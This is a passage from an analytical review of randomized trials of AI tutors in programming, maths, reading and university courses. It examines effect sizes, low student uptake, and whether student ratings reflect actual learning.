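After each problem, an LLM counts the student's serious attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fix a typo or the spacing. The algorithm uses the count to update its estimates of where the student started, how fast they learn and how good they are likely to become. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems, picks the most promising and sets the first problem in it. Once the student finishes that problem, it recalculates. A student who solves a medium problem on loops at the first serious attempt would probably get a hard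 one next, while a student who needs seven attempts might get another medium one.

Earlier tutoring software also matched problems to students, but the tutor in this trial used better information. The earlier software usually tracked only whether an answer was right, which is little help in judging programmers because they rarely get a program to run the first time. In this trial, the number of serious attempts explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for the total number of submissions.

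At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person, without digital devices. Those with matched problems scored 0.15 SD higher (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Everyone had the same tutor and lectures, so this is the effect of the sequence alone. It is modest, but it adds to whatever students gained from the tutor and the course.

The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Some of the others never took the exam, and the researchers excluded 29 flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students because the algorithm started working only halfway through their shortened course. That reason is sensible, and the two groups lost almost equal shares of students. But including the final-year students lowers the estimate to 0.11 SD, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

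Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, based on the yearly gain of 0.20 to 0.30 SD typical of high-performing school systems. The estimate that six weeks in Benin City equaled two years of schooling used the same method with a slower yearly rate. Chung's conversion suits Python poorly because a beginner can learn a lot of the language in a few months. Angel Chung, the first author, told The Hechinger Report, in *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

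Beginners gained 0.22 SD from matched problems, while students with some Python experience had no detectable gain. Both estimates are imprecise, and by a rough calculation the difference between them could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the fixed sequence may have suited experienced students well enough.

The same trial also tested teaching style by randomly giving each student's tutor one of three personalities. One drew out the student's own reasoning, another drilled the student and gave immediate feedback, and a third acted as a study companion. Exam scores and engagement did not differ significantly between the three, although the estimates are too noisy to rule out small differences. This suggests that once a tutor withholds the solution, its manner matters less than its designers might hope. It doesn't show that instructions are unimportant, because all three versions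 were told to withhold answers and keep replies short.

It is less clear why the matched sequence worked. Its students got harder problems on average than the fixed group, and the difficulty alone might have helped them. To rule this out, the researchers looked at a pilot study that had assigned difficulty at random. Harder problems had no statistically significant benefit overall in the pilot and mainly helped students who already knew some Python, which doesn't fit the gains among beginners in the main trial.

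However, the pilot analysis has only 28 students. Its estimate of the benefit from problems one level harder is 0.42 SD, nearly three times the effect to be explained, with an interval from well below zero to above 1. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out harder problems as the explanation. A better test would give some students a fixed but harder sequence of problems.

### Explaining the mistake or making students fix it

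*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, November 2026) reports an experiment that varied what happens after a student gets something wrong. The participants were 400 American adults recruited online who had just failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each practised three new problems and then took a test without help.

One problem described a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but someone might write x + 2y = 500, removing a whole side instead of just the gate. What this person saw next depended on the group to which chance had assigned them:

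- The correct-answer group saw only the right equation.
- The generic group also saw a prepared explanation and a diagram.
- The personalised group got all of this, plus two or three sentences in which an LLM explained their particular mistake.
- The Socratic group had to fix the mistake in a chat with an LLM tutor. It might ask for the perimeter of a yard with no gate, and then how the gate changes it. If six replies did not lead to the right equation, the tutor gave it.

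The table shows average scores on the final test. "Practised skills" covers harder versions of the three practice problems. The missing-side problem is the type everyone failed at the start, and the combined problem required several skills at once.

| Feedback | Practised skills | Missing side | Combined problem | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
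| Generic explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

Personalised explanations had no detectable benefit. On all three measures, people who got them scored slightly lower than people who got only the generic explanation, though these differences could be due to chance. This result goes against a common hope that AI tutors are valuable because a model can diagnose each student's mistake. The study's design may partly explain the result, since people got the personalised explanation in addition to the generic one, and it may have repeated the same points or given them too much to read.

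The Socratic tutor did better, leading people to the right equation after 64% of their mistakes. They scored 0.24 SD higher on the practised skills than the two explanation groups combined, although Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. The evidence is weak, since a difference at least this large would occur 4.8% of the time if the tutors were equally effective. The difference is also partly due to the personalised group's low scores. Compared with the generic explanation group alone, the Socratic group scored about six points higher, which could be due to chance. The Socratic tutor had no detectable advantage on the other two problems, so the trial doesn't show that its students understood equations more broadly.

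The Socratic tutor also differed from the explanations in several ways. It made people try again, split the problem into smaller questions, responded to each person's mistakes and used a friendly tone. Requiring a correct answer before moving on might have produced much of the benefit, and software can do that without an LLM.

### More practice or better practice?

The Socratic group practised for nearly twice as long as the others. With the extra six minutes, the explanation groups could have done almost three more problems at their own pace, doubling their practice. The experiment therefore shows that 13 minutes with a Socratic tutor taught the practised skills better than 7 minutes with explanations, but not which would teach more in the same time.

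Extra problems could plausibly have closed a nine-point gap. On the missing-side problem, average scores rose from 15% to 64% after about seven minutes of practice on related problems, even among people who saw only correct answers. Some of that rise would have happened without any teaching, because the researchers had selected people who had just got such a problem wrong. Still, practice with simple feedback seems to have helped a lot.

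The Taiwanese trial has a less obvious version of the same problem. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but The Hechinger Report says that students with matched problems practiced for about an hour per module, while the rest practiced for half an hour or less. Over ten modules, that is at least five extra hours. Chung and colleagues write that the gains came without more instruction time, which is true only if practice isn't counted.

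The researchers think the matched sequence worked because students spent more time on the platform. In their analysis, that time accounts for essentially the whole effect on the exam. But nobody assigned students to spend more or less time, and the researchers caution that the link may not be causal. Harder problems also take longer, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean students were more absorbed in the work.

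In the Turkish school, where every group had the same session length, the tutor designed to teach did no better than a textbook. The two designs that raised scores both led students to practise about twice as long. The extra practice time could plausibly explain the gains, though the trials also differed in the students' ages, the subject and the AI model. The Harvard students learned more in less time with their tutor than in class, but that trial did not compare different tutor designs.

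As with the after-school sessions in Benin City, the extra time a design takes is a drawback only if students would otherwise have spent it studying. In a 40-minute lesson they would, so a trial for that setting would give every group the same amount of time and let students with quicker feedback do more problems. Asher and colleagues expect the Socratic tutor would still do better for people with many gaps in their knowledge, while quick feedback would be more efficient for those who can nearly solve the problems alone.

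## Do AI tutors raise achievement over whole courses and school years?

In most of the trials described so far, researchers or teachers decided when students used the tutor. The Harvard team supervised students over Zoom, and the Turkish classes worked through set problems in 90-minute sessions. A university or school district that buys an AI tutor often just makes it available for a term or a year. Students then decide whether to use it, what to ask and what other studying to give up for it.

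A tutor that teaches well in a supervised hour may achieve much less under these conditions. Many students may never use it, and some will try it in September but stop by November. Others may use it in place of better help. A student who asks the tutor a question instead of going to the professor's office hours gains only the difference between what the two would have taught, and loses if office hours would have taught more.

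Two American trials published in 2026 followed students for a semester or longer. At the University of Maryland, students in classes with an AI tutor got lower grades than students in classes without one. In Tennessee, middle-school pupils who had an AI tutor alongside practice software gained slightly in maths. In both trials, most students made little use of the AI.

### A study assistant at the University of Maryland

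The University of Maryland considered giving every instructor an AI study assistant for their courses, but its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a randomized trial first. She is the senior author of the resulting paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues. It covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025, in subjects from the sciences to the humanities.

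The assistant ran on GPT-4o inside the university's course website. When a student asked a question, the software looked for relevant passages in materials the instructor had selected, and the model used them to write its reply. Instructors could set the assistant either to explain things directly or to act as a tutor. With the direct setting, it presumably worked much like an ordinary chatbot with access to course materials.

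The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose who in each group would get the assistant. Fifteen of the 30 instructors got it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The cleanest comparison uses only the groups in which everyone taught the same course, because it doesn't depend on how similar different courses are.

In that comparison, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in classes with the assistant. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian article about the trial, reports a difference of 4.1 points out of 100, based on 1,353 students. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, or 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Homework scores did not improve either, whereas both chatbots in the Turkish school had raised practice marks. First-generation students, whose parents didn't complete college, lost more than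 twice as much as other students.

Students with access to the assistant were also less active on the course website. In the same-course comparison, they viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD). Their recorded participation, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower.

### A large loss from very little use

Only 14.6% of the students who had access to the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those users had just one session, as Playtech reports. If the assistant had affected only the students who opened it, the loss across all courses would imply:

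loss per user = 2.9 / 0.146 ≈ 20 points out of 100

That would be about two letter grades on the usual American scale, and many of these students had tried the assistant only once. The same calculation for participation gives a drop of about 6 SD per user, which is practically impossible. Most of the measured differences must therefore have come from something other than students using the assistant.

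No pattern among the users can explain lower grades in classes where about 85% of students never opened the assistant. This is a problem for the most natural explanation, that students let the AI do their thinking, though that may well describe some users. Jing Liu, the lead author, said in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that looking up answers may make studying seem more efficient while bypassing the "productive struggle" that learning requires. Liu and colleagues classified the requests and found that 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% concerned practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The 73.8% includes requests for explanations, which are an ordinary part of tutoring.

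The survey evidence that the assistant displaced questions to instructors has the same limit. Within the classes that had the assistant, users were more likely than non-users to say they had asked their instructor fewer questions about the course. The assistant may have replaced those conversations, or it may have appealed to students who already preferred not to approach their instructors.

Rice suggested that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and so prompted students to use other AI tools, an explanation that could apply to non-users too. If so, the trial measured the effect of an instructor's apparent approval of AI more than the effect of this tutor. Instructors may also have changed their teaching. Those who expected the assistant to handle routine questions might have posted less on the course website or set fewer online activities, leaving the whole class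 with less to do there.

### Can 30 instructors carry the conclusion?

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) called the study important but questioned its headline result. There are good reasons to doubt that result, starting with the small number of instructors.

The trial randomly assigned instructors rather than students to the two conditions, so it compares 15 instructors with 15 others, and the same-course comparison includes even fewer. Instructors also give the grades, and some are stricter than others. If the average grades of instructors teaching the same course typically varied by about five points, two groups of 15 would often differ by two points by chance alone, and smaller groups would often differ by more.

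The measure of engagement has a similar weakness. Students generate a lot of recorded participation if their instructor runs a weekly online quiz and a discussion board, but almost none if the instructor holds discussions in the classroom and gives quizzes on paper, however hard they work. If the group without the assistant happened to have a few more instructors who used online quizzes and discussion boards, the trial would show a large drop in "engagement" even if the assistant had not changed any student's behavior.

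Playtech also reports no significant difference in the share of assignments students submitted or in whether they met deadlines. Students who were disengaging from their courses would probably have missed more deadlines, so the drop in participation may reflect how instructors used the website more than how much students studied. Liu and colleagues expected some website activity to fall harmlessly, for example because students could ask the assistant about course logistics instead of looking them up.

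The trial makes it unlikely that simply offering this assistant raised grades by a worthwhile amount. It is weaker evidence that the assistant lowered them, and the 0.37 SD figure shouldn't be read as the harm an AI tutor does to a student who uses it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, a smaller study of an introductory marketing course, also tested a tutor that drew on course materials. It found no significant difference in academic performance, interest in the course or students' confidence in their abilities.

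### Khanmigo in Tennessee's remedial maths sessions

The Tennessee trial gave pupils much less freedom over when they worked. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed about 2,500 pupils in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. All had at some point been in the district's remedial maths programme, which consists of daily sessions of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of roughly four to eight, led by a teacher or specialist.

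In each school, the researchers chose one or two of the three grades at random. Pupils in those grades spent their remedial sessions on Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available beside every exercise. The other grades still got help with maths in their usual sessions, which in most schools included practice software without a chatbot. Attendance was 94% in both groups, so extra lesson time can't explain the results.

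Khan Academy used each pupil's latest score on MAP, the standardized test also used in the Tutor CoPilot trial, to choose exercises at the right level. Khanmigo replied with hints and questions rather than answers. Pupils could type to it or click a suggested prompt, such as a request for help with the current problem.

Pupils in the Khan Academy grades practised on the platform for an average of about 30 minutes a week, including those whose scores had improved enough for them to leave the remedial programme. Pupils still in the programme practised for 45 minutes a week in the second year. The timetable set aside at least two hours, but schools cancelled or shortened sessions for tests, assemblies and staff absences. Pupils still practised far more than they usually do on such platforms when nobody schedules the time.

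Pupils used Khanmigo much less. Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages from the second year to records of their exercises. Of these pupils, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days. Even in exercises where they made a mistake, the median pupil messaged Khanmigo just 17% of the time.

The table shows what the messages contained. A click on a suggested prompt counts as a message.

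| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to judge because a tutor that asks questions naturally gets short answers, and a pupil may have thought hard before typing "48". But messages that clearly showed mathematical thinking came to only about 24 per pupil over the whole school year. One pupil asked for the answer because the exercise was already marked wrong and redoing it seemed pointless.

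### What two years of Khan Academy did for test scores

Being in a grade assigned to use Khan Academy raised maths scores by an estimated 0.06 SD per school year (95% confidence interval about −0.01 to 0.13). The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more. Only the second-year estimate is clearly above zero, and the difference between the two years could be due to chance.

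These averages include pupils who left the remedial programme partway through the year and so stopped getting Khan Academy through it. For pupils who took part for a full second year, the estimated effect is about 0.14 SD. This estimate assumes pupils who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice, so it is probably somewhat too high.

The effects are small, but they were measured on a standardized test in ordinary schools with the usual interruptions. The second-year average of 0.08 SD is half the 0.16 SD that large American tutoring programmes achieve on such tests. The software licence costs about $15 per pupil per year, and the schools were already paying the staff who ran the sessions.

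Oreopoulos and Low named Tennessee's annual state test as a second main outcome, but their August 2026 paper doesn't yet report it. This result is important because Khan Academy used MAP scores to choose exercises, so pupils may have practised skills that MAP happens to test. The state test has no such link to the platform.

### Was it the chat or the practice?

The trial can't separate Khanmigo's effect from that of the practice software, because the same pupils got both. Separating them would have required another group of grades that used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

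The researchers instead compare their result with an earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI, which Oreopoulos co-authored. It was not a randomized trial, but it used the same test and found that each hour of practice added 0.0047 SD on average. In classrooms where pupils mastered skills most efficiently, the figure was 0.0086. Pupils in the Tennessee trial averaged 10.8 hours in the second year, so practice alone would predict:

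10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD

10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD

The measured effect of 0.08 SD is within this range, so Khanmigo may have contributed nothing. But this estimate is uncertain, with an interval from just above zero to about 0.17. Khanmigo could easily have contributed a few hundredths of an SD, which would be large relative to the total, without the effect being detected.

Oreopoulos and Low also found that, among pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week improved more on the test. Among pupils who mastered the same number of skills, those who chatted more did no better. This is only limited evidence against the chat. If a conversation helped a pupil master a skill, comparing pupils with equal numbers of skills would leave out that benefit. Pupils who were stuck also had more reason to chat, which could make chatting look less helpful than it was.

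The best argument that most of the gain came from practice is that pupils rarely used the chat. They didn't use it in five out of six exercises where they made mistakes, so it would have needed a very large effect in the rest to account for the gain.

### Why didn't pupils ask for help?

*One Click Away* found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to Khanmigo after 29 January 2026, when Khan Academy made it open by default shortly after an exercise loaded. The small obstacle suggested by the title was apparently not all that put pupils off. Typing out a question takes effort, and a pupil has to know what they don't understand before they can ask about it.

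Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders reached a similar view, acknowledging three years after Khanmigo's launch that it had been "a non-event" for most students. In a redesign that came too late for the trial, Khanmigo is active throughout practice instead of waiting for pupils to begin.

Fading novelty may have contributed too, though the evidence is mixed. Pupils still in the remedial programme had about 2.6 chats a week with Khanmigo in both autumn 2025 and spring 2026, even though their weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes. Pupils new to the programme in its second year gained more than those in their second year with it (0.22 against 0.09 SD). Boredom with a familiar platform could explain the difference, but so could the fact that the pupils who had improved most in the first year had often left remedial maths.

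An earlier study at William & Mary, an American university, shows that a decline over time can have causes other than novelty wearing off. Janice Zhang and her colleagues gave half of an introductory programming class a chatbot, CodeTutor, for a semester. According to *Does AI in the classroom facilitate deep learning in students?* (2024), these students finished with better course scores but rated the chatbot as less and less able to understand their questions, and they increasingly turned to human teaching assistants. The assignments had become harder, and students often pasted them in without saying what they had tried. Current models would handle the harder assignments better, but not necessarily questions from students who don't explain where they are stuck.

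### Children who never opened the platform

Pupils who are given time for a tutor may not use even the basic software. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (August 2026), a brief for schools from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, reviews the evidence and includes the finding mentioned earlier that 40 to 47% of students working on their own never used their AI platform.

The finding comes from two trials in elementary schools, reported in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). The platform taught reading by giving children stories at their level and individual feedback. Some children worked on it alone, and others had a person with them who checked in, encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The 40 to 47% figure is for the 235 children in the groups that worked alone (90 in one district and 145 in the other), most of them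 from low-income families. It can't be assumed to apply to AI tutors in general, since nearly all the pupils in Tennessee tried Khanmigo.

The schools were supposed to provide at least two 30-minute sessions a week, but children working alone averaged only 2.2 minutes a week in one district and 5.2 in the other. The paper's abstract and the Stanford brief both describe these as averages for children who used the platform, but the paper's results show that they also include children who never used it. Counting only users, the averages were about 3.6 and 9.8 minutes a week. Users spent 13 and 26 minutes on the platform in the weeks when they opened it, but they opened it in only four or five weeks of programmes that lasted 14 to 31 weeks.

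Higher-achieving children were more likely to use the platform, and children in special education were less likely. A tutor meant to help struggling readers catch up could therefore widen the gap even if it worked equally well for everyone who used it.

Having a person in the room increased use of the platform by about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second. It did not make children more likely to open the platform at all, and reading scores did not improve. These results don't show that the platform fails to teach reading, because every child had access to it and the extra use in the first district came to only about 22 minutes over the whole programme.

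The Stanford brief reports similarly low use in a much larger group. Of 181,000 students with access to a maths practice platform, 41% never logged on and only 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. Differences between teachers, schools and districts explained more than half of the variation in use. This suggests that schools can do a lot to raise use, and some evidence from Arizona supports that. Teachers there assigned problems on Goblins, a maths website whose AI tutor could talk and draw as well as type. Barshay reports that half of about 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, although only 6% used it for half an hour. Students who solved more problems scored higher on a year-end test, but Goblins was not assigned at random, and keener students may have done more maths.

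The brief advises schools to use AI mainly to support human tutors, as in the Tutor CoPilot trial. Matthew Kraft, the economist whose averages for human tutoring appeared earlier, was more open to using software without a tutor. He told Langreo that personalised learning can succeed without a lasting relationship with a tutor, and that adaptive software shows promise when schools organise its use well. The Tennessee results fit his view better than the view that only human tutoring works.

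### More tutoring or better tutoring?

The difference in use between the supervised trials and the longer ones is large.

| Trial | Time set aside | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | One supervised lesson | Median of about 49 minutes |
| English in Benin City | Two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks | 72% attendance |
| Remedial maths in Tennessee, second year | 25 to 40 minutes a day | 45 minutes of practice and 2.7 chats a week |
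| Reading in two US districts, working alone | At least two 30-minute sessions a week | 2 and 5 minutes a week |
| Courses at Maryland | None | 15% of students ever used the assistant |

Low use explains why the reading trials found no effect, but it doesn't fully explain the Tennessee results. At 72% attendance, students in Benin City had about 13 hours of sessions, not much more than the 10.8 hours of Khan Academy practice in Tennessee's second year. Yet the English effect in Benin City was nearly three times as large. The Nigerian students spent those hours with the chatbot itself. But they also had lessons that the comparison group didn't get, whereas pupils in Tennessee were compared with pupils who got other remedial teaching.

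Researchers have not established how much time students need to spend with an AI tutor to benefit. The Stanford brief proposes 90 minutes a week, based on research on human tutors. Pupils in Tennessee appear to have gained from half that, but no trial has randomly assigned students to different amounts of time with an AI tutor.

Oreopoulos and Low describe a companion experiment that more directly tests whether using the tutor more helps pupils learn. During a single maths class in the same district, they randomly varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Pupils with AI help were more likely to get the next question right. On a short test about a week later, the effect was positive but small, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

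## Do students' ratings show how much they learned?

Several trials also asked students for their opinions, which are much easier to collect than test scores because a chatbot can ask for a rating after every conversation, while a fair test takes planning and lesson time. If students always learned most from the tutors they rated highest, schools and developers could rely on ratings instead of tests.

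Students' ratings sometimes match how much they learned. The University of Copenhagen (2025) describes an experiment in which 175 students had ChatTutor, ordinary ChatGPT or regular teaching without AI. Students with ChatTutor learned more than the other two groups. They also enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 234 high-school students.

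The table compares students' opinions with their results in the Copenhagen experiments and the trials from earlier sections. Each row describes the first group relative to the second.

| Comparison | What students reported | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard: AI tutor or class | More engagement and motivation | Higher scores (4.4 against 3.6) |
| Copenhagen: ChatTutor or ChatGPT | More enjoyment | More learning |
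| Tutor CoPilot: tutor with or without the tool | Same session rating, about 4.8 out of 5 | 66% against 62% passed the exit ticket |
| Eedi: live tutoring or written hints | Helpfulness 3.9 against 3.6 out of 5, from 27 replies | 61 to 66% against 56% right on the next topic |
| Turkey: GPT Base or textbook | No detectable difference in perceived learning | Exam marks 17% lower |
| Turkey: GPT Tutor or textbook | Thought they had done better on the exam | No detectable difference |
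| Error correction: Socratic tutor or explanations | More interest, less frustration | 0.24 SD higher on practised skills |
| Error correction: personalised explanation or correct answer only | Helpfulness 4.8 against 4.2 out of 6 | 42% against 41% on practised skills |

Kestin told the Harvard Gazette that he had not expected Harvard students to find the AI lesson more engaging. The team also asked about enjoyment and "growth mindset", the belief that effort can improve ability, but the article gives results only for engagement and motivation. The average ratings for both rose along with average test scores, but this doesn't mean that the most engaged students learned the most.

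### Full marks and few replies

Pupils whose tutors worked without Tutor CoPilot rated their sessions 4.765 out of 5 on average, and the average was practically identical for pupils whose tutors had the tool. An average that high means at least 76% of the ratings were fives, because every other rating is at least one point lower. Most pupils therefore could not have given a higher rating to a better session than usual.

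The survey was also too imprecise to detect a gain of the size that the tool produced. Suppose that every extra pupil who passed the exit ticket because of the tool rated the session a full point higher as a result:

0.04 extra passes × 1 point = 0.04 points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in ratings runs from about −0.07 to 0.07, which includes a rise of 0.04. The survey could not have detected a rise that small, so the unchanged rating doesn't prove that pupils were indifferent to learning more.

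Wang and colleagues had predicted that ratings would improve. They asked pupils to rate the tutor, to say whether the tutor cared about understanding and about how well the pupils did, and to say whether they believed they could learn maths even when it was hard. None of the answers changed detectably. The researchers suggest that pupils switched tutors too often for the tool to affect their views. This explanation is plausible for a question about whether a tutor cares, but less so for a rating of the session that has just ended.

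Pupils rated only about 47% of the sessions. If those who were bored or stuck tended to skip the survey, the average rating would make the sessions look better than they were. The ratings could also hide a difference between the groups if the tool changed which pupils replied.

Low response was a bigger problem in the Eedi trial, where only 27 of the 165 students answered the final survey. Students who received tutoring rated its helpfulness 3.9 out of 5, while those who received written hints rated them 3.6. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, there is a 75% chance that students really found tutoring more helpful than hints. By contrast, the test results made it nearly certain that LearnLM prepared students better than hints did for the next topic.

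The 3.9 rating also covers both LearnLM and human tutoring, because students in the tutoring group had both, so it can't show which they preferred. The rating doesn't support the paper's conclusion that tutoring was "an enjoyable experience" either, because students rated how helpful it was.

Most of the 18 tutors interviewed about Tutor CoPilot found it helpful, especially for phrasing explanations and breaking down difficult ideas. Some complained that its suggestions were "too smart" for the pupils' grade level, a fault that a pupil might experience only as a confusing message. The tutors' praise should be weighed against the fact that tutors left the tool unused in about 70% of sessions.

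Eedi's tutors also liked LearnLM. Fourteen of the 17 chose being able to support several students at once as its most useful feature, and one was disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions. These reactions are good evidence that the tool made the tutors' job easier, but that is only indirectly related to whether students learned more.

### What the Turkish students believed

Students in the Turkish school filled in a short survey after each exam. They misjudged how much they had learned, even though they had just tried to solve problems alone and so were better placed to judge than someone rating a chatbot halfway through an exercise.

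GPT Base students scored lower on the exam than the textbook group but did not report that they had learned less or done worse. GPT Tutor students did about as well as the textbook group but thought they had done better, and they found the practice session more useful for the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were too optimistic about how much the chatbots had helped them.

The Hechinger Report describes this as overconfidence and says that GPT Tutor students thought they had done "significantly better". The difference was statistically significant but small. If half of the textbook group had rated their performance above a given point on the scale, about 55% of the GPT Tutor group would have done so. The difference in perceived usefulness was larger, equivalent to 50% versus about 61%.

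The finding that GPT Base students didn't notice the harm is less secure. Their exam marks fell by about 0.2 SD. Their view of how much they had learned changed by an estimated −0.08 SD on the scale underlying their answers, with an interval from about −0.24 to 0.08, so they may have sensed none of the loss or most of it. The uncertainty is probably larger than this interval suggests, because the analysis of these opinion questions doesn't account for students who shared a classroom or answered the survey more than once.

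Students had some idea of how well they had done. Those whose earlier grades were one SD above average rated their exam performance about 0.28 SD higher and scored about 0.53 SD higher. They could tell to some extent whether they were strong at maths, but it is much harder to tell what a particular study tool has contributed.

Another question asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up for the AI's help. GPT Base students offered 2.2 minutes more than the textbook group, and GPT Tutor students offered 3.7 minutes more. These offers were sensible because both chatbots had greatly improved students' practice marks. But students who correctly value a tool's help with today's problems can still be wrong about how much it teaches them.

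### When one more question is too many

Eedi's tutors saw good teaching come into conflict with pupils' satisfaction within single conversations. When a pupil found the right answer, LearnLM would ask them to explain it. Tutors generally thought these questions were sound. All five tutors interviewed praised them but also said they sometimes went on too long. One tutor described the typical pupil's reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

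The tutors most often edited drafts because of pacing. In the tutor's example, another question wasted time if the pupil was right, but if the pupil had guessed, the explanation would have revealed it. A low rating from an impatient pupil doesn't distinguish the two cases. The paper says tutors must weigh the long-term benefit of struggle against the risk that the student gives up, and calls this a fundamental challenge for current AI.

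The trial can't show whether the edited messages increased learning or just kept pupils happier, because every pupil received them. An edit may have done both if a pupil was about to stop paying attention.

Questions don't have to be frustrating, however. In Asher and colleagues' online experiment on fencing problems, people used a six-point scale to rate their sessions. Those with the Socratic tutor rated their frustration 2.5, against 3.2 with generic explanations and 3.1 with personalised ones. Their interest averaged about 4.7, against 4.1 and 4.2. They also found the session less draining, although it lasted nearly twice as long. The researchers had expected the extra time to make the Socratic tutor more of a burden.

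Much of the difference from Eedi may come from when the tutors stopped asking questions. Asher's tutor confirmed a correct equation, explained it briefly and let the person move on, whereas LearnLM tended to keep asking. Another difference is that Asher's participants were adults who had signed up for a paid session, while Eedi's were teenagers in a maths lesson.

People may find a demanding tutor more pleasant when their effort succeeds. Among the 99 people with the Socratic tutor, each corrected mistake was associated with about 0.4 SD less frustration, 0.45 SD more interest and higher test scores, compared with a mistake left uncorrected. But correcting mistakes wasn't randomly assigned, so abler people may simply have enjoyed the session more.

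### Why effort can feel like failure

The best-known experiment on this question did not involve AI, but two of its five authors, Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller, later ran the Harvard tutor trial. Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning* (2019) describes the study, which Louis Deslauriers led. After 11 weeks of standard teaching in an introductory physics course, the researchers randomly assigned half of the students to an active class and the other half to a highly polished lecture on the same material. The groups then swapped formats for another topic.

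After each class, students rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a lot from this lecture" and answered 12 multiple-choice questions. They scored higher on the questions after active learning but felt they had learned more from the lecture. Deslauriers and a colleague repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don’t know when they’re learning*.

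The Australian National University's summary, *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*, lists three explanations the researchers gave. Students may mistake the ease of following a good lecture for understanding. Beginners know too little about a subject to judge their own grasp of it. Students who struggle with a problem may conclude that the teaching has failed, even though the struggle is part of how they learn.

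Suppose a lecturer clearly derives the pressure at the bottom of a water tank, and one student follows every step. Another student spends ten minutes on the same problem, forgets the density and has to start again. The first student leaves feeling confident and the second feels slow, but on a test the next day, the second might be the one who remembers that density matters. Reading a chatbot's clear worked solution feels much like following the lecture.

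Deslauriers called actual learning and the feeling of learning "strongly anticorrelated". The experiment compared two ways of teaching, and students learned more from one but felt they had learned less from it. This doesn't show that the individual students who felt they had learned most had learned least.

The mismatch may also fade as students get used to working this way. Boise State University points out that the students had little experience of classes that relied on their participation. Deslauriers said course evaluations rose in all the Harvard courses his team had converted to active learning. Kestin now shows students the study's results on the first day of class so they expect to struggle. Students might therefore rate a demanding AI tutor lower after their first session than after their tenth, even if the tutor had not changed.

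### A medical school where students liked the harder class

A later trial with a similar design found that students' feelings and learning changed in the same direction. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, randomly assigned 146 second-year medical students to a lecture one day and an interactive session the other. The two topics were high blood pressure and reading electrocardiograms. Both formats used the same slides, patient cases and questions. In the interactive session, teams had a minute or two to discuss each question before the instructor explained the answer.

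After the interactive session, students scored 0.27 SD higher and rated their feeling of learning 0.56 SD higher. The survey was adapted from Harvard's, so different questions are unlikely to explain the opposite result. But these students had already worked in teams during their first year. The interactive session was also fairly gentle, since students always got an explanation soon after they struggled.

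Even here, students' feelings were a poor guide to who had benefited. The published model implies that students whose earlier grades put them in the lower half of their year gained about 0.48 SD on the test from the interactive session. Those in the upper half gained only 0.05 SD, which could easily be chance, yet their feeling of learning rose by 0.48 SD. A school relying on a survey would have concluded that the new format worked for everyone, even though the stronger students had no detectable gain on the test.

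Other studies of teaching are less informative but suggest the Harvard result was not a fluke. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compared existing university courses and found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. Nobody assigned these classes at random, so other differences between the courses may have contributed. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that an active workshop was associated with higher knowledge and confidence but not with better evaluations. Only 39 students completed their questionnaire.

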